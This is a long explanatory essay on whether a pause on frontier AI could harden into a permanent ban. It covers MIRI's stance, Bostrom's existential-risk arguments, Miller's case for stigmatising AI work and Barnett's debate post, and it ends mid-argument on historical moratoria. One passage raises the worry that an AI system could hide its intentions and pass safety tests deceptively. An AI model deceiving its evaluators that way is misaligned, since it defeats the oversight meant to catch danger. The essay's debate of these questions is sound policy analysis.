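# The worry that a backlash against AI could end in a permanent ban

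## Why people who fear AI also fear never building it

Some people who warn that artificial intelligence could kill everyone also believe that never building it would be a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds both views. In *The Problem*, its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) worldwide. Yet Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's public campaign and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring such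 AI about as fast as possible before he concluded that making it safe would take separate and difficult work.

From 2000 to about 2022, the nonprofit MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build such AI without disaster. It has since turned to warning about the danger, according to MIRI (2025). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, wrote papers that supply much of the reasoning for fearing both AI and never building it.

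The two beliefs conflict only if stopping AI for a while would mean stopping it for good, which is the main point in dispute.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Many people in this debate expect superintelligence to follow AGI fairly quickly, so when they talk about humanity never building AGI, they usually mean never building superintelligence either.

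An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. MIRI's 90% is a P(doom) conditional on governments not acting.

Society can misjudge the danger of AI by undershooting, with so little caution that somebody builds dangerous AI, or by overshooting, with so much fear that it forgoes advanced AI altogether. Lasting stigma could cause overshoot even without a law. Stigma here means social disapproval strong enough to hurt people who defend AI or work on it. A pause advocate is someone who campaigns to halt frontier AI development for any length of time, whether six months or centuries.

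### Stagnation as a catastrophe

From the start, Bostrom used "existential risk" to cover more than extinction, though many people treat the two as synonyms. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts the dangers into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, people survive, but something permanently blocks them from developing much further. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a tiny fraction of what was possible. A whimper is the slow decay of an advanced civilisation.

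Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" lists both badly programmed superintelligence and a permanent halt to progress among the dangers to humanity. In one of its scenarios, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect its government from revolt. Such a government could permanently hold humanity below its potential. Bostrom thought other stable social arrangements might also thwart progress. He pointed to regions that struggle to build institutions for growth, and to long periods of history in which progress stood still or went backwards.

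He thought crunches were much less probable than bangs and advised against letting them dominate people's thinking. But he said a substantial slowdown in technological or economic development would be a reason to reconsider. A halt to frontier AI would be narrower, since other technologies could keep advancing, at least for a time.

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* replaced his earlier names for types of existential risk with four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, his term for close to the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. He counts this as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, even if nobody dies of it.

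A permanent ban on AGI belongs in that class only if humanity cannot get near technological maturity without AGI. Bostrom believes it cannot. He told Florence Read in a 2023 interview that he thinks every path to a really great future leads through machine superintelligence. The classification does not establish this claim about technology. Someone can accept all four classes and still regard a permanent ban as a bearable loss if they expect people with narrower tools to get most of the way to maturity, given enough time.

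### Delay and never

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each of them, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷, which leaves room for about 10³⁸ simulated human lives. Bostrom counted the same number as lost for every century of delay, or about 10²⁹ potential lives a second. For readers who doubt that people can be simulated, he also did the sum with biological humans. At 10¹⁰ around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

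Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed, though he granted that it looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades, so whether settlement happens at all matters far more than when. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

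A little algebra shows how a number of that size arises. Suppose that the usable future lasts T years and yields value at an even rate, and let p be the probability that humanity gets to use it. A delay of d years leaves an expected value proportional to p × (T − d). If waiting raises the probability by Δp, the trade breaks even at

d = T × Δp / (p + Δp).

Suppose the future would last one billion years and a delay would raise the chance of success by one percentage point. The delay is worthwhile if it lasts less than 10 million years when the chance rises from 99% to 100%, or less than nearly 20 million years when it rises from 50% to 51%. A pause of a century would use up one ten-millionth of that future. If the chance of success is 50%, such a pause is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about five millionths of a percentage point.

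If the delay d lasts for the whole period T, the expected value falls to zero, whatever the value of p. By this calculation, a permanent ban is as bad as extinction. The chance that a pause never ends therefore matters much more than its length. If that chance is q, a pause is worth having only while q is below 1 − p₀/p₁, where p₀ is the probability of a good outcome if building goes ahead now and p₁ is the probability after a pause that does end.

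| Chance of a good outcome if building goes ahead now | Chance after a pause that ends | Highest tolerable chance that the pause never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |

The 10% in the top row is 100% minus MIRI's estimate of P(doom), and the other inputs are hypothetical. Someone with that P(doom) who also thinks waiting would help a lot can consider the permanent absence of AGI a catastrophe, suspect that a halt would probably never end, and still want the halt. Someone who already thinks a good outcome is likely should reject the same halt if it has a one-in-eight chance of becoming permanent, even if both people have the same values.

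The calculation is crude in at least two ways. It gives a permanent ban the same value as extinction, zero, although billions of people would go on living under a ban. Anyone who values those lives will tolerate a higher q. It also leaves out other threats that might destroy civilisation during the wait, and including them would lower the tolerable q.

People now apply Bostrom's 2003 calculation to AGI, but it concerns settling space, which a species might conceivably do without AGI. Still, the 10²³ biological humans in his cautious estimate are a tiny fraction of the 10³⁸ simulated ones. If a permanent ban on AGI also ruled out simulated minds, someone who accepts both estimates and simply adds up lives would have to conclude that even a humanity spread across the supercluster had lost nearly everything. Some readers will take that as a reason to distrust adding up lives this way.

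The phrase "astronomical waste" has blurred the distinction between delaying expansion into space and never expanding. Bostrom coined it for the loss caused by delay, but later writers usually mean the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term.

All of this assumes an impersonal view, on which possible future people also count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count, though the slightly looser version Bostrom discussed in 2003 included people who will come to exist. Extinction is then bad mainly for its victims. Bostrom estimated that it would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he put in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction is very important but doesn't override all other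 aims.

Speed matters if some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, because with slow progress they would die of old age first. Bostrom thought it rash to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1%, and the benefit might be billions of years of subjective life. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being whoever enjoys it, should always choose safety over speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh deaths from ageing against deaths in a catastrophe.

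In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom wrote that if a good future has to include the people alive today, then even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a major existential risk. He left that condition unresolved, but in 2026 he calculated what people alive today would lose from delay. An eighty-year-old would almost certainly die before a fifty-year pause ended, so for them it would be nearly the same as a permanent ban.

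### From slowing to a permanent ban

Proposals to restrain AI run along a scale:

- Slowing keeps development going at a lower speed. Safety rules, legal liability or plain cost can bring it about, and one country can do it alone.
- A pause is a halt to frontier AI development whose authors intend it to end.
- An indefinite moratorium is a halt with no end date. It may or may not state an exit condition, meaning what must be true before anyone lifts the halt.
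- A permanent ban is a halt that nobody ever lifts, whether or not anyone intended that.

People can decide to pause AI development, but whether the pause becomes a permanent ban depends on what later people decide, so nobody living under it can know. The laws, inspectors and penalties are the same whether repeal is a decade away or will never come. The declared length does not settle the question either, because a parliament can repeal a ban it called permanent or keep renewing a six-month pause.

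An exit condition makes a difference if someone can check whether it has been met and has the authority to act on the result. A moratorium might be set to last "until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe". If it also stops the research that might show this, or if no demonstration would ever satisfy a frightened public, the moratorium is in effect a permanent ban, even though its supporters could sincerely deny it.

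A very long halt raises a related problem even if it has a fixed end. By the 2003 calculation, a thousand-year delay is trivial, but this assumes that a civilisation able to resume the work still exists at the end. Bostrom told Read in 2023 that ours was unlikely to stay on track for that long.

### The view before the alarm

Concern about overshoot drew wide notice only in 2023, but MIRI's leaders already feared that AGI would never be built. On 25 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that the institute's leadership thought humanity never building AGI would be "the worst catastrophe in history". He said that humanity would lose nearly all of the future's value, and that this was "basically just unacceptably bad as an option". At least for MIRI, these dates count against reading the concern as a retreat by people who had raised an alarm and then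 disliked the result. Bensinger quoted the statement again in 2023, and *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), a LessWrong post, records that exchange in full.

Bensinger was speaking for other people, in a few lines and without an argument. Still, the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* also implies that never building AI would lose "nearly all of the future's value", and MIRI later published a statement under its own name that fits this view. Its mission and strategy update said that its goal had always been to make humanity more likely to get safely through the transition to a world with smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). That goal implies that MIRI does not want to rule out such a world.

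Bensinger described how bad the outcome would be but did not estimate how likely it was, and in 2022 few people would have asked him to. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, until about the time of Bostrom's interview, critics usually complained that people who wanted to hold AI back were attempting the impossible.

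## Spring and summer 2023: public alarm rises, and stigma is proposed as a brake

Before 2023 hardly anyone with influence had proposed stopping AI, so few people worried that a halt might become permanent. That changed within about ten weeks. In March, well-known scientists and businesspeople asked for a halt. In May, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. A day later, a psychologist argued that moral disgust could delay AGI for decades.

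### The letter and the statement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large risks from new technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Nate Soares of MIRI.

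The letter called for a pause of at least six months, and its fallback moratorium had no stated length. It came close to setting an exit condition by saying that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Labs and independent experts were to spend the pause writing protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI did not say who would decide when this point had come. It admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, that the necessary governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

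FLI intended the halt to end. It said that the pause would not cover AI research in general, and it looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people enjoyed the systems they already had. But a footnote to the letter lists human cloning, human germline modification (heritable changes to a person's genes), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics as technologies on which society had "hit pause". Cloning and eugenics are odd examples of a pause, since few people want either halt to end. In its answers to questions, FLI instead cited the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists had stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA because of possible hazards, and at Asilomar they prohibited some and wrote rules under which others could go ahead. FLI credited the conference with leading to huge progress in biotechnology, but it did not explain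 why a halt on AI would end as the one on recombinant DNA had.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement did not call for a pause or any other policy, so people building the technology could sign it.

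The statement changed who could say such things in public. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a preamble in which the organisers wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to overcome this. Social disapproval had until then worked against people who talked about extinction, but after the heads of the labs signed, people could imagine it working against the labs.

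How much public opinion had changed is harder to establish. The Center for AI Safety cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, but it did not give the pollster, the question or the sample size. A single figure from after ChatGPT's release can't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. It is also weak evidence of what policies people wanted, because someone who considers AI a threat may not want a halt, or may not care enough to vote on it.

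### Miller's case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, posted *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) to the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 May. He entered it in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, on the probability that somebody develops AGI by January 2043. Miller argued that forecasters focused on technical difficulty and assumed that talent and money would keep flowing in. He thought an angry public could cut off both. He said he was only predicting a backlash, without judging whether it would be good.

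He expected the backlash to begin with harm from narrow AI, or systems built for particular tasks. Millions of lawyers, accountants, journalists and graphic designers might lose their jobs. These people are educated and politically engaged, and they would have time to organise. He put this 5 to 20 years away. He also expected disgust at sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and horror at killings by hacked cars or drones. Films and novels since *Frankenstein* had prepared people to see all this as one evil.

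The stigma would then slow AGI in four ways, each of which makes the next one easier:

- Researchers leave. Miller imagined parents disowning them, spouses divorcing them and landlords refusing to rent to them. AI researchers are used to prestige and have never had to grow a thick skin, and they could earn good money in gaming, cybersecurity or crypto.
- Investors leave. Many already avoid weapons, tobacco and pornography. A large company that owns a small AI lab would be tainted as a whole, so its shares would fall until it closed or sold the lab.
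- Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking, legal advice and even catering refuse to deal with AI companies, for fear that the taint will spread to them.
- Governments legislate. Miller thought that laws rarely work without a stigma already in place, and that prosecutors could in the meantime use existing laws against reckless endangerment.

The last step addresses a common objection to any ban on AGI, that enforcing it would take a police state. Miller argues that if most of the world thinks AGI research is evil, ordinary people will report friends, relatives and colleagues who do it, much as they would report human traffickers.

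Miller's precedents for turning disgust into law were chemical weapons, which governments banned after the public saw what mustard gas did in the First World War, and human cloning, which became morally unacceptable in the 1990s and then illegal in many places. He used cannabis to show that a law is hard to keep once people stop disapproving. The stigma on the drug in the United States has weakened since the 1960s, and many states have legalised it. This is the only example in his essay of a stigma wearing off, and it took decades even though millions of people enjoyed cannabis and could see that it had not destroyed their friends.

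Miller doesn't say how a stigma on AGI would lift. He concludes that it might delay AGI until it is clearer whether and how AGI can be aligned (made to reliably pursue what people want). A law could be written to end at that point, but it is difficult to see how a stigma would, since it has no text to amend and no official who can declare it over. The stigma would also make itself harder to end, because AI researchers would be best placed to report that alignment had succeeded, and the public would by then regard them as mad scientists.

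A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Miller whether this could mean that humanity never creates AGI. He replied that a backlash could delay it by many decades or even centuries, and "may even reduce the likelihood that we ever develop AGI", though he added that never is a very long time. The possibility did not seem to trouble him much. When a LessWrong reader complained that he had left out the immense benefits of AGI, he called those benefits speculative and "faith-based". He also said that if people come to see AI as evil, they will stop believing in the benefits, and might be right to. That remark should alarm anyone who shares MIRI's view that never building AGI would be a catastrophe, because people lift a ban when they think they are missing something, and in Miller's account the stigma would stop them from thinking so.

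Miller's best-developed comparison has the same difficulty. He said activists had crushed research on intelligence, behaviour genetics and evolutionary psychology by deterring students, blocking grants and keeping papers out of leading journals. He believes these fields had a great deal to offer society and lost their potential to "political demonization". If he is right, stigma can suppress valuable work for decades, whether or not the work is dangerous.

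### Objections from his readers

Several readers doubted that a backlash on this scale would happen. One argued that AI is too broad to attract a single stigma, and that people would blame the makers of killer robots or deepfakes while other companies condemned those products and sold useful ones. The same reader thought behaviour genetics a poor comparison because it is a niche subject with little money behind it. Another said that if the reasoning about sex held, the internet and video games would be illegal by now. A third noted that nuclear weapons and nuclear power still exist despite decades of protest, and that AI research is easier to do in private than work that needs controlled materials.

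A LessWrong commenter predicted that some state would treat AGI as a matter of national security. Miller answered that the United States was the only serious contender at the time and that its companies could simply stop. He admitted he was unsure whether moral instincts that evolved to regulate small groups could work across billions of people.

The objection most relevant to the fear of overshoot came from a reader who agreed with Miller that anger was likely. The reader thought that misuse of narrow AI would trigger it but that most of the danger lay elsewhere, so the response would be badly aimed and too weak to make a real difference. On this view, a backlash could burden medical software and chatbots while leaving frontier training alone. Miller replied that a few million committed activists would be enough because they would vastly outnumber the people in the industry, which addresses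 the strength of a backlash but not its aim.

### One dial for all technology

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, approached the problem of aim from the other side in "The Dial of Progress". The economics podcast EconTalk (2023) recorded an episode about the essay on 27 June, soon after it was published. Mowshowitz takes the risk of extinction seriously, and he wanted to understand why the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, whose intelligence he respected, had answered warnings about AI with arguments that seemed very poor to him.

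His theory was that they believed public debate could not handle a distinction between AI and everything else. In their view, society has, in effect, one dial, and turning it up means fewer permits and vetoes and more houses, energy, science and AI, while turning it down means the reverse. If so, a warning about extinction turns down the whole dial instead of producing a narrow rule against dangerous training runs, and the resulting AI rules protect established companies and restrict everyday uses without preventing the catastrophe. Someone who believes this will refuse to concede even a good argument for caution, because they think the concession would do harm even if the argument were true.

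Mowshowitz drew his evidence from the pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson suggested letting small groups deliberately infect themselves and isolate, so that immunity could build up in a controlled way. Cowen treated this as equivalent to letting the virus spread. When Hanson objected, Cowen answered that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". Much of the later fight over Covid did come down to whether to have more restrictions or fewer. But Mowshowitz recalled that policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings became more sensible over time, and he credited people who had kept insisting on the details. He concluded that the dial partly exists. One commenter thought this too generous and said officials had created the bluntness themselves by simplifying their advice until it was wrong.

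Outside AI, Mowshowitz clearly feared setting the dial too low more than setting it too high. If he controlled the dial, he would turn it up as far as it would realistically go, although he accepted that this might get everyone killed. He expected a richer and more hopeful society to make better decisions, including about AI. He proposed that people worried about extinction campaign for housing, energy and science, and put more effort into private work with labs and officials. He hoped their opponents would stop dismissing the danger in return.

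He was writing about caution in general and did not predict a permanent ban. But if society has a single level of caution toward all new technology, a halt to AI would be part of a wider mood and would last as long as that mood did. Evidence that AI had become safe would not be enough to end it. Permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense is also easier to imagine if technology in general stalls than if only AI does.

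### Extinction, jobs and power

In one paragraph of its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate all the jobs, replace them, or take control of civilisation. In its answers to questions, the institute added discrimination and the concentration of economic power. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the chief executive of Getty Images, the picture agency, both signed, and no signatory had to say which of these worries they shared. This is a good way to collect signatures, but it leaves unclear what would satisfy the people who signed.

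The fears call for different remedies. Fear of extinction is about systems that nobody has built yet, and in principle good evidence of safety would relieve it. Anger over lost work could grow if AGI turned out to be safe, because a safe system would do the job reliably. One of Miller's readers made this case, quoting OpenAI's stated aim of building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and arguing that mass unemployment would follow if the plan succeeded. Changes in ownership or law might settle worries about concentrated power, but no safety test could. So a halt that campaigners won by warning of extinction might persist because of anger over lost jobs, long after safety researchers were ready to end it.

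Campaigners have the most influence over the fear of extinction, because it depends on expert argument and few people would arrive at it from their own experience. Job losses make people angry without any campaigning, though people can still disagree about whom to blame. Another of Miller's readers wanted to communicate often and truthfully with people who lose their jobs, so that they would blame AGI companies. Miller expected the companies to blame immigrants or outsourcing instead.

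Campaigners who turn the public against AI cannot choose people's reasons for opposing it. In *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, Miller guessed that economic populists on the left might oppose AI over unemployment and inequality, and religious conservatives out of disgust at "simulated souls". The two groups could vote for the same ban. A generous welfare state might eventually reconcile the populists to AGI, but it is hard to think of anything an AI lab could publish that would reconcile the religious conservatives.

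Miller had told LessWrong readers that he would probably recommend a backlash as a strategy, and he did. He later told a National Conservatism conference, "We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A reader objected that Miller had said he didn't want AI to become a partisan issue but then presented it as a liberal project, which might lead liberals to support AI.

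Other people who feared AI were wary of mass movements for this reason. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay called them "dumb, hard-to-aim at exactly the right things", but thought a movement to shut down AI might arise anyway, and would be worse if people who understood the extinction risk stayed out of it. Miller wanted "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades without anyone getting hurt. The reader who had written about unemployment answered that controlling stigma so precisely was neither feasible nor desirable, and that fear of going too far had already kept people who worry about AI from acting. Bostrom, who spoke about herds and stigma that November, was more afraid of going too far.

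## September 2023: the argument that an AI pause would not end

Miller had left open how a stigma on AI would ever lift. In September 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argued that even a pause that governments meant to be short could continue indefinitely.

Barnett wrote *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom consider AI one of the gravest dangers. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised the debate. In *Debate series* (2023), West said that the Future of Life Institute's letter was unlikely to stop AI development but had drawn a lot of attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk. The first posts appeared on 16 September, and Barnett's followed three days later.

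Barnett thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market and would have no fixed, predictable end. By advanced AI he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of equivalent thinking.

Barnett's range of 10% to 50% covers a halt that ends after fifteen years as well as one that never ends. He gave no figure for a permanent ban and did not find one particularly plausible, so the range can't serve as the chance that a pause never ends in the calculation based on *Astronomical Waste*. It also depends on how likely governments are to act at all, so someone who expects no serious restrictions would give a low number even if they thought any halt would last a long time.

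### Why a temporary pause would continue

Barnett described three ways an indefinite pause could come about. Governments could write one into law, out of a fear like the one people have of human cloning. They could declare a temporary pause and then extend it, as he said Germany had done with a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011. Or they could make safety rules so strict that they amount to a ban, without anyone having to vote for a ban or its extension. He compared this to nuclear power in the United States, where companies may legally build reactors but total capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

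Barnett expected others to take over a pause once it began, including workers afraid of losing their jobs and people who prefer things as they are. When pressed in the comments, he added environmentalists who might fear uncontrolled growth and cultural conservatives who might fear for traditional values. He thought most popular ideologies contained some reason to fear AI. One reader who doubted the rest of his argument agreed with this part and said that people lobbying to protect jobs could easily become far more influential than people worried about extinction.

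Barnett's main reason for expecting an extension was that nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Many people who fear AI worry that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination, so passing a test might show only that it is good at passing tests. Without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these systems, Barnett did not expect any company to meet a standard of proof within six months, and he doubted that one could do so in decades, or perhaps even centuries. If a government pauses AI until someone proves it is safe, it will have to extend the pause at every review.

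The argument depends heavily on the word "prove". Regulators approve drugs on strong evidence and occasionally withdraw one that turns out to be harmful. If they treated AI the same way, companies might eventually meet the standard, though people would still dispute whether they had. Barnett expected that dispute to go on indefinitely. When a reader suggested that society could lift the pause once alignment research had advanced, he replied that at any given time many people would say researchers hadn't done enough, so lifting it would go against their wishes.

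Someone who wants a halt can accept all of this and still conclude that the pause should continue, because if nobody can tell a safe system from a deceptive one, a government that lifts the pause risks everyone's lives. Barnett disagreed because he thought deception was unlikely. GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality, and he saw no strong reason to expect AI systems' motives to go wrong in new situations if their other abilities carried over well. So he was predicting that the public would keep AI banned because of a danger he considered small.

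Progress in hardware also makes a pause harder to end. Chips keep improving during a halt, so when it ends, companies can train much more powerful models almost at once. People call this a compute overhang, compute being the processing power used to train and run AI. The jump gets bigger the longer the pause lasts. Barnett thought that a society that expected this jump might keep extending the pause, or lift it only very slowly.

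In *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (2023), Thomas Larsen worried about the same jump. Larsen, who worked at the Center for AI Policy, which was drafting AI legislation, thought a six-month pause would probably just delay training runs that companies had already scheduled. Greg Colbourn, a pause advocate, suggested in a comment that regulators could raise the compute limit gradually and test the models trained at each step. This would prevent a sudden jump, but someone would still have to decide to make the first increase.

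### Enforcement

Barnett then asked how governments could sustain a pause for decades. He pointed out that they have repeatedly failed to get rid of tax havens, because a small country can gain a lot by becoming one. A country that built AGI while others held back would gain much more, and Barnett thought it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

Barnett also expected cheating on a pause to get cheaper. From an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he reckoned that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised hardware prices by 1000%, he thought continued progress might bring them back to their old level within a decade. That is about right, since prices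 eleven times as high would need roughly three and a half halvings to fall back, which would take seven to ten years.

Better algorithms would shorten this period. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision had halved about every nine months. If both trends continued during the ban and algorithms for AGI improved as fast, the two trends would offset the elevenfold increase in about two years.

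Larsen, who favoured strong controls, used similar assumptions. In his illustration, the compute needed to build dangerous AI falls by a factor of 2.5 every year, so a regulator has to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored compute to stay below that amount. After ten years, the limit would be nearly ten thousand times lower. Rules that had applied only to a few giant data centres would affect many ordinary businesses.

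One of Barnett's readers objected that making hardware ten times more expensive would also remove much of the incentive to improve it, because large profits pay for the improvements. A commenter on Larsen's essay said it was a huge uncertainty how strongly chip supply would respond. If chipmakers cancelled factories as soon as demand from AI companies fell, prices would fall more slowly and the overhang would be smaller. If they had committed to their plans years ahead, the old trend would continue for some time. Neither Barnett's decade nor the two-year figure accounts for this, so both may overstate how hard the ban would be to maintain.

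Barnett concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said this was uncertain. As an illustration, he quoted a vignette by Bostrom in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and officials review anything suspicious. Barnett didn't accuse pause advocates of wanting this. He thought the need for such a state was either a reason to expect an indefinite pause to fail or a sign of how much harm it would do, and that either possibility weakened the case for campaigning for one.

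If governments can't keep a pause going for more than a few decades, it would only delay AGI, and by Bostrom's 2003 reasoning a delay of that length hardly matters. A permanent ban is possible only if some authority can enforce it for centuries. Barnett acknowledged that if an indefinite pause was feasible at all, humanity could overshoot and never create AI.

### What it would cost

Barnett granted that a pause would give people more time for safety research, philosophy and policy, but thought each extra year would bring less benefit while the costs might grow. He listed several costs:

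- Countries might have to go to war with any that refused to join, and a world government might be needed to hold the agreement together.
- Distrust and corruption might outlast the pause. He noted that East Germans, decades after reunification, are still much more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians.
- People would miss out on the wealth that AI could bring, perhaps several orders of magnitude per person, and on faster cures for disease and ageing.
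- Humanity might never build AI.

Barnett challenged the argument in *Astronomical Waste* that makes long delays seem a small loss. He said it depended on the assumptions that twice as many galaxies are twice as good, that people alive today can be replaced without moral loss, that benefits count equally whenever they come, and that humanity's descendants will build an equally valuable civilisation however long they wait. He thought the last assumption was weak because, if human values are as fragile as people who fear AI often say, a million years of cultural and biological change could also ruin them.

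In the calculation from *Astronomical Waste*, changes in human values during a delay would make each future year less valuable the longer the delay lasted. The longest tolerable delay would then be much shorter than millions of years, but the effect on a thirty-year pause would be small. Human values would also change in a world with AI, possibly faster, so this is an argument for building AI soon only if AI would help to preserve them.

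Barnett wrote least about the permanent ban. He suggested that a stable world government might persist for centuries, until people came to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. Some other disaster could then kill everyone, or humans could evolve into a different species. He found it "somewhat paradoxical" for people who care about the long-term future to promote a regime with a significant chance of ending like this. He preferred compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems, though he said both were hard to judge without details.

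Barnett's position depended heavily on how dangerous he thought AI was, as became clear in the comments. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked for his probability of doom if AI systems did not care about humans. Barnett said about 65% for extinction within a century if no AI cared at all, and perhaps 25% if a small minority did, or if AI systems cared about people roughly as much as people care about conserving wildlife. Kokotajlo was surprised that anyone who put the first figure above 50% would fear an accidental permanent pause more than continuing to develop AI. Barnett answered that AI systems would probably not be that indifferent, because he expected companies to train them to care.

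### Halts that ended and halts that lasted

Barnett based his forecast partly on history. He divided moratoriums on technology into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans, and separately cited the German case as a temporary halt that became permanent.

| Halt | Start | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Scientists agreed on precautions at Asilomar in February 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 |
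| Consumer genetic health tests (United States) | November 2013 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company 23andMe to sell one test in February 2015 and others in 2017 |
| Federal funding for some gain-of-function research (United States) | October 2014 | The government resumed funding in December 2017, with a new review process |
| Nuclear tests (United States, Soviet Union, Britain) | November 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed. A 1963 treaty banned tests except underground |
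| Human reproductive cloning | From 1997 | Many countries banned it, and the bans remain |
| Heritable editing of human embryos | Europe from 1997, United States from 2015 | Many countries prohibit it, and the US Congress kept renewing its restriction |
| Older German nuclear reactors | March 2011 | Parliament voted that summer to close all the country's reactors, and the last three shut in April 2023 |

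The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests is a poor example of a temporary halt that became a ban. Barnett says that countries later codified it in the 1963 treaty, but the Soviet Union had already broken it. That fits his warnings about defection better than his claim that halts tend to continue. The treaty lasted partly because it let countries keep testing weapons underground. France and China never signed it and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

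Germany is a better example, but its plan to give up nuclear power predated its three-month moratorium. A 2002 law already provided for closing the reactors, and Angela Merkel's government had extended their working lives only in the autumn of 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, she suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for safety checks. In May, the government's reactor safety commission found the plants fairly robust. An ethics commission still recommended leaving nuclear power within ten years, and parliament set a deadline of 2022, which the government extended slightly during the energy crisis. The reassuring technical evidence arrived before parliament's decision but made little difference, because opposition to nuclear power was decades old and never depended on the safety checks.

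The American restriction on editing embryos is the clearest case of a temporary restriction that keeps being extended. In December 2015, Congress barred the FDA from considering applications for clinical trials that involve heritable changes to human embryos. The restriction is part of an annual spending law, so it expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept it in force this way without having to declare a permanent ban. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

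Cloning supports Miller's idea that stigma can work without a law. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, yet nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone anywhere. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001 but lets licensed researchers clone embryos for study, so a ban can be narrow and still last.

The announced length of a halt does not explain whether it ended. Germany's was meant to last three months and became permanent, while the pause on gain-of-function funding had no end date and lasted three years. Three other differences seem to matter more.

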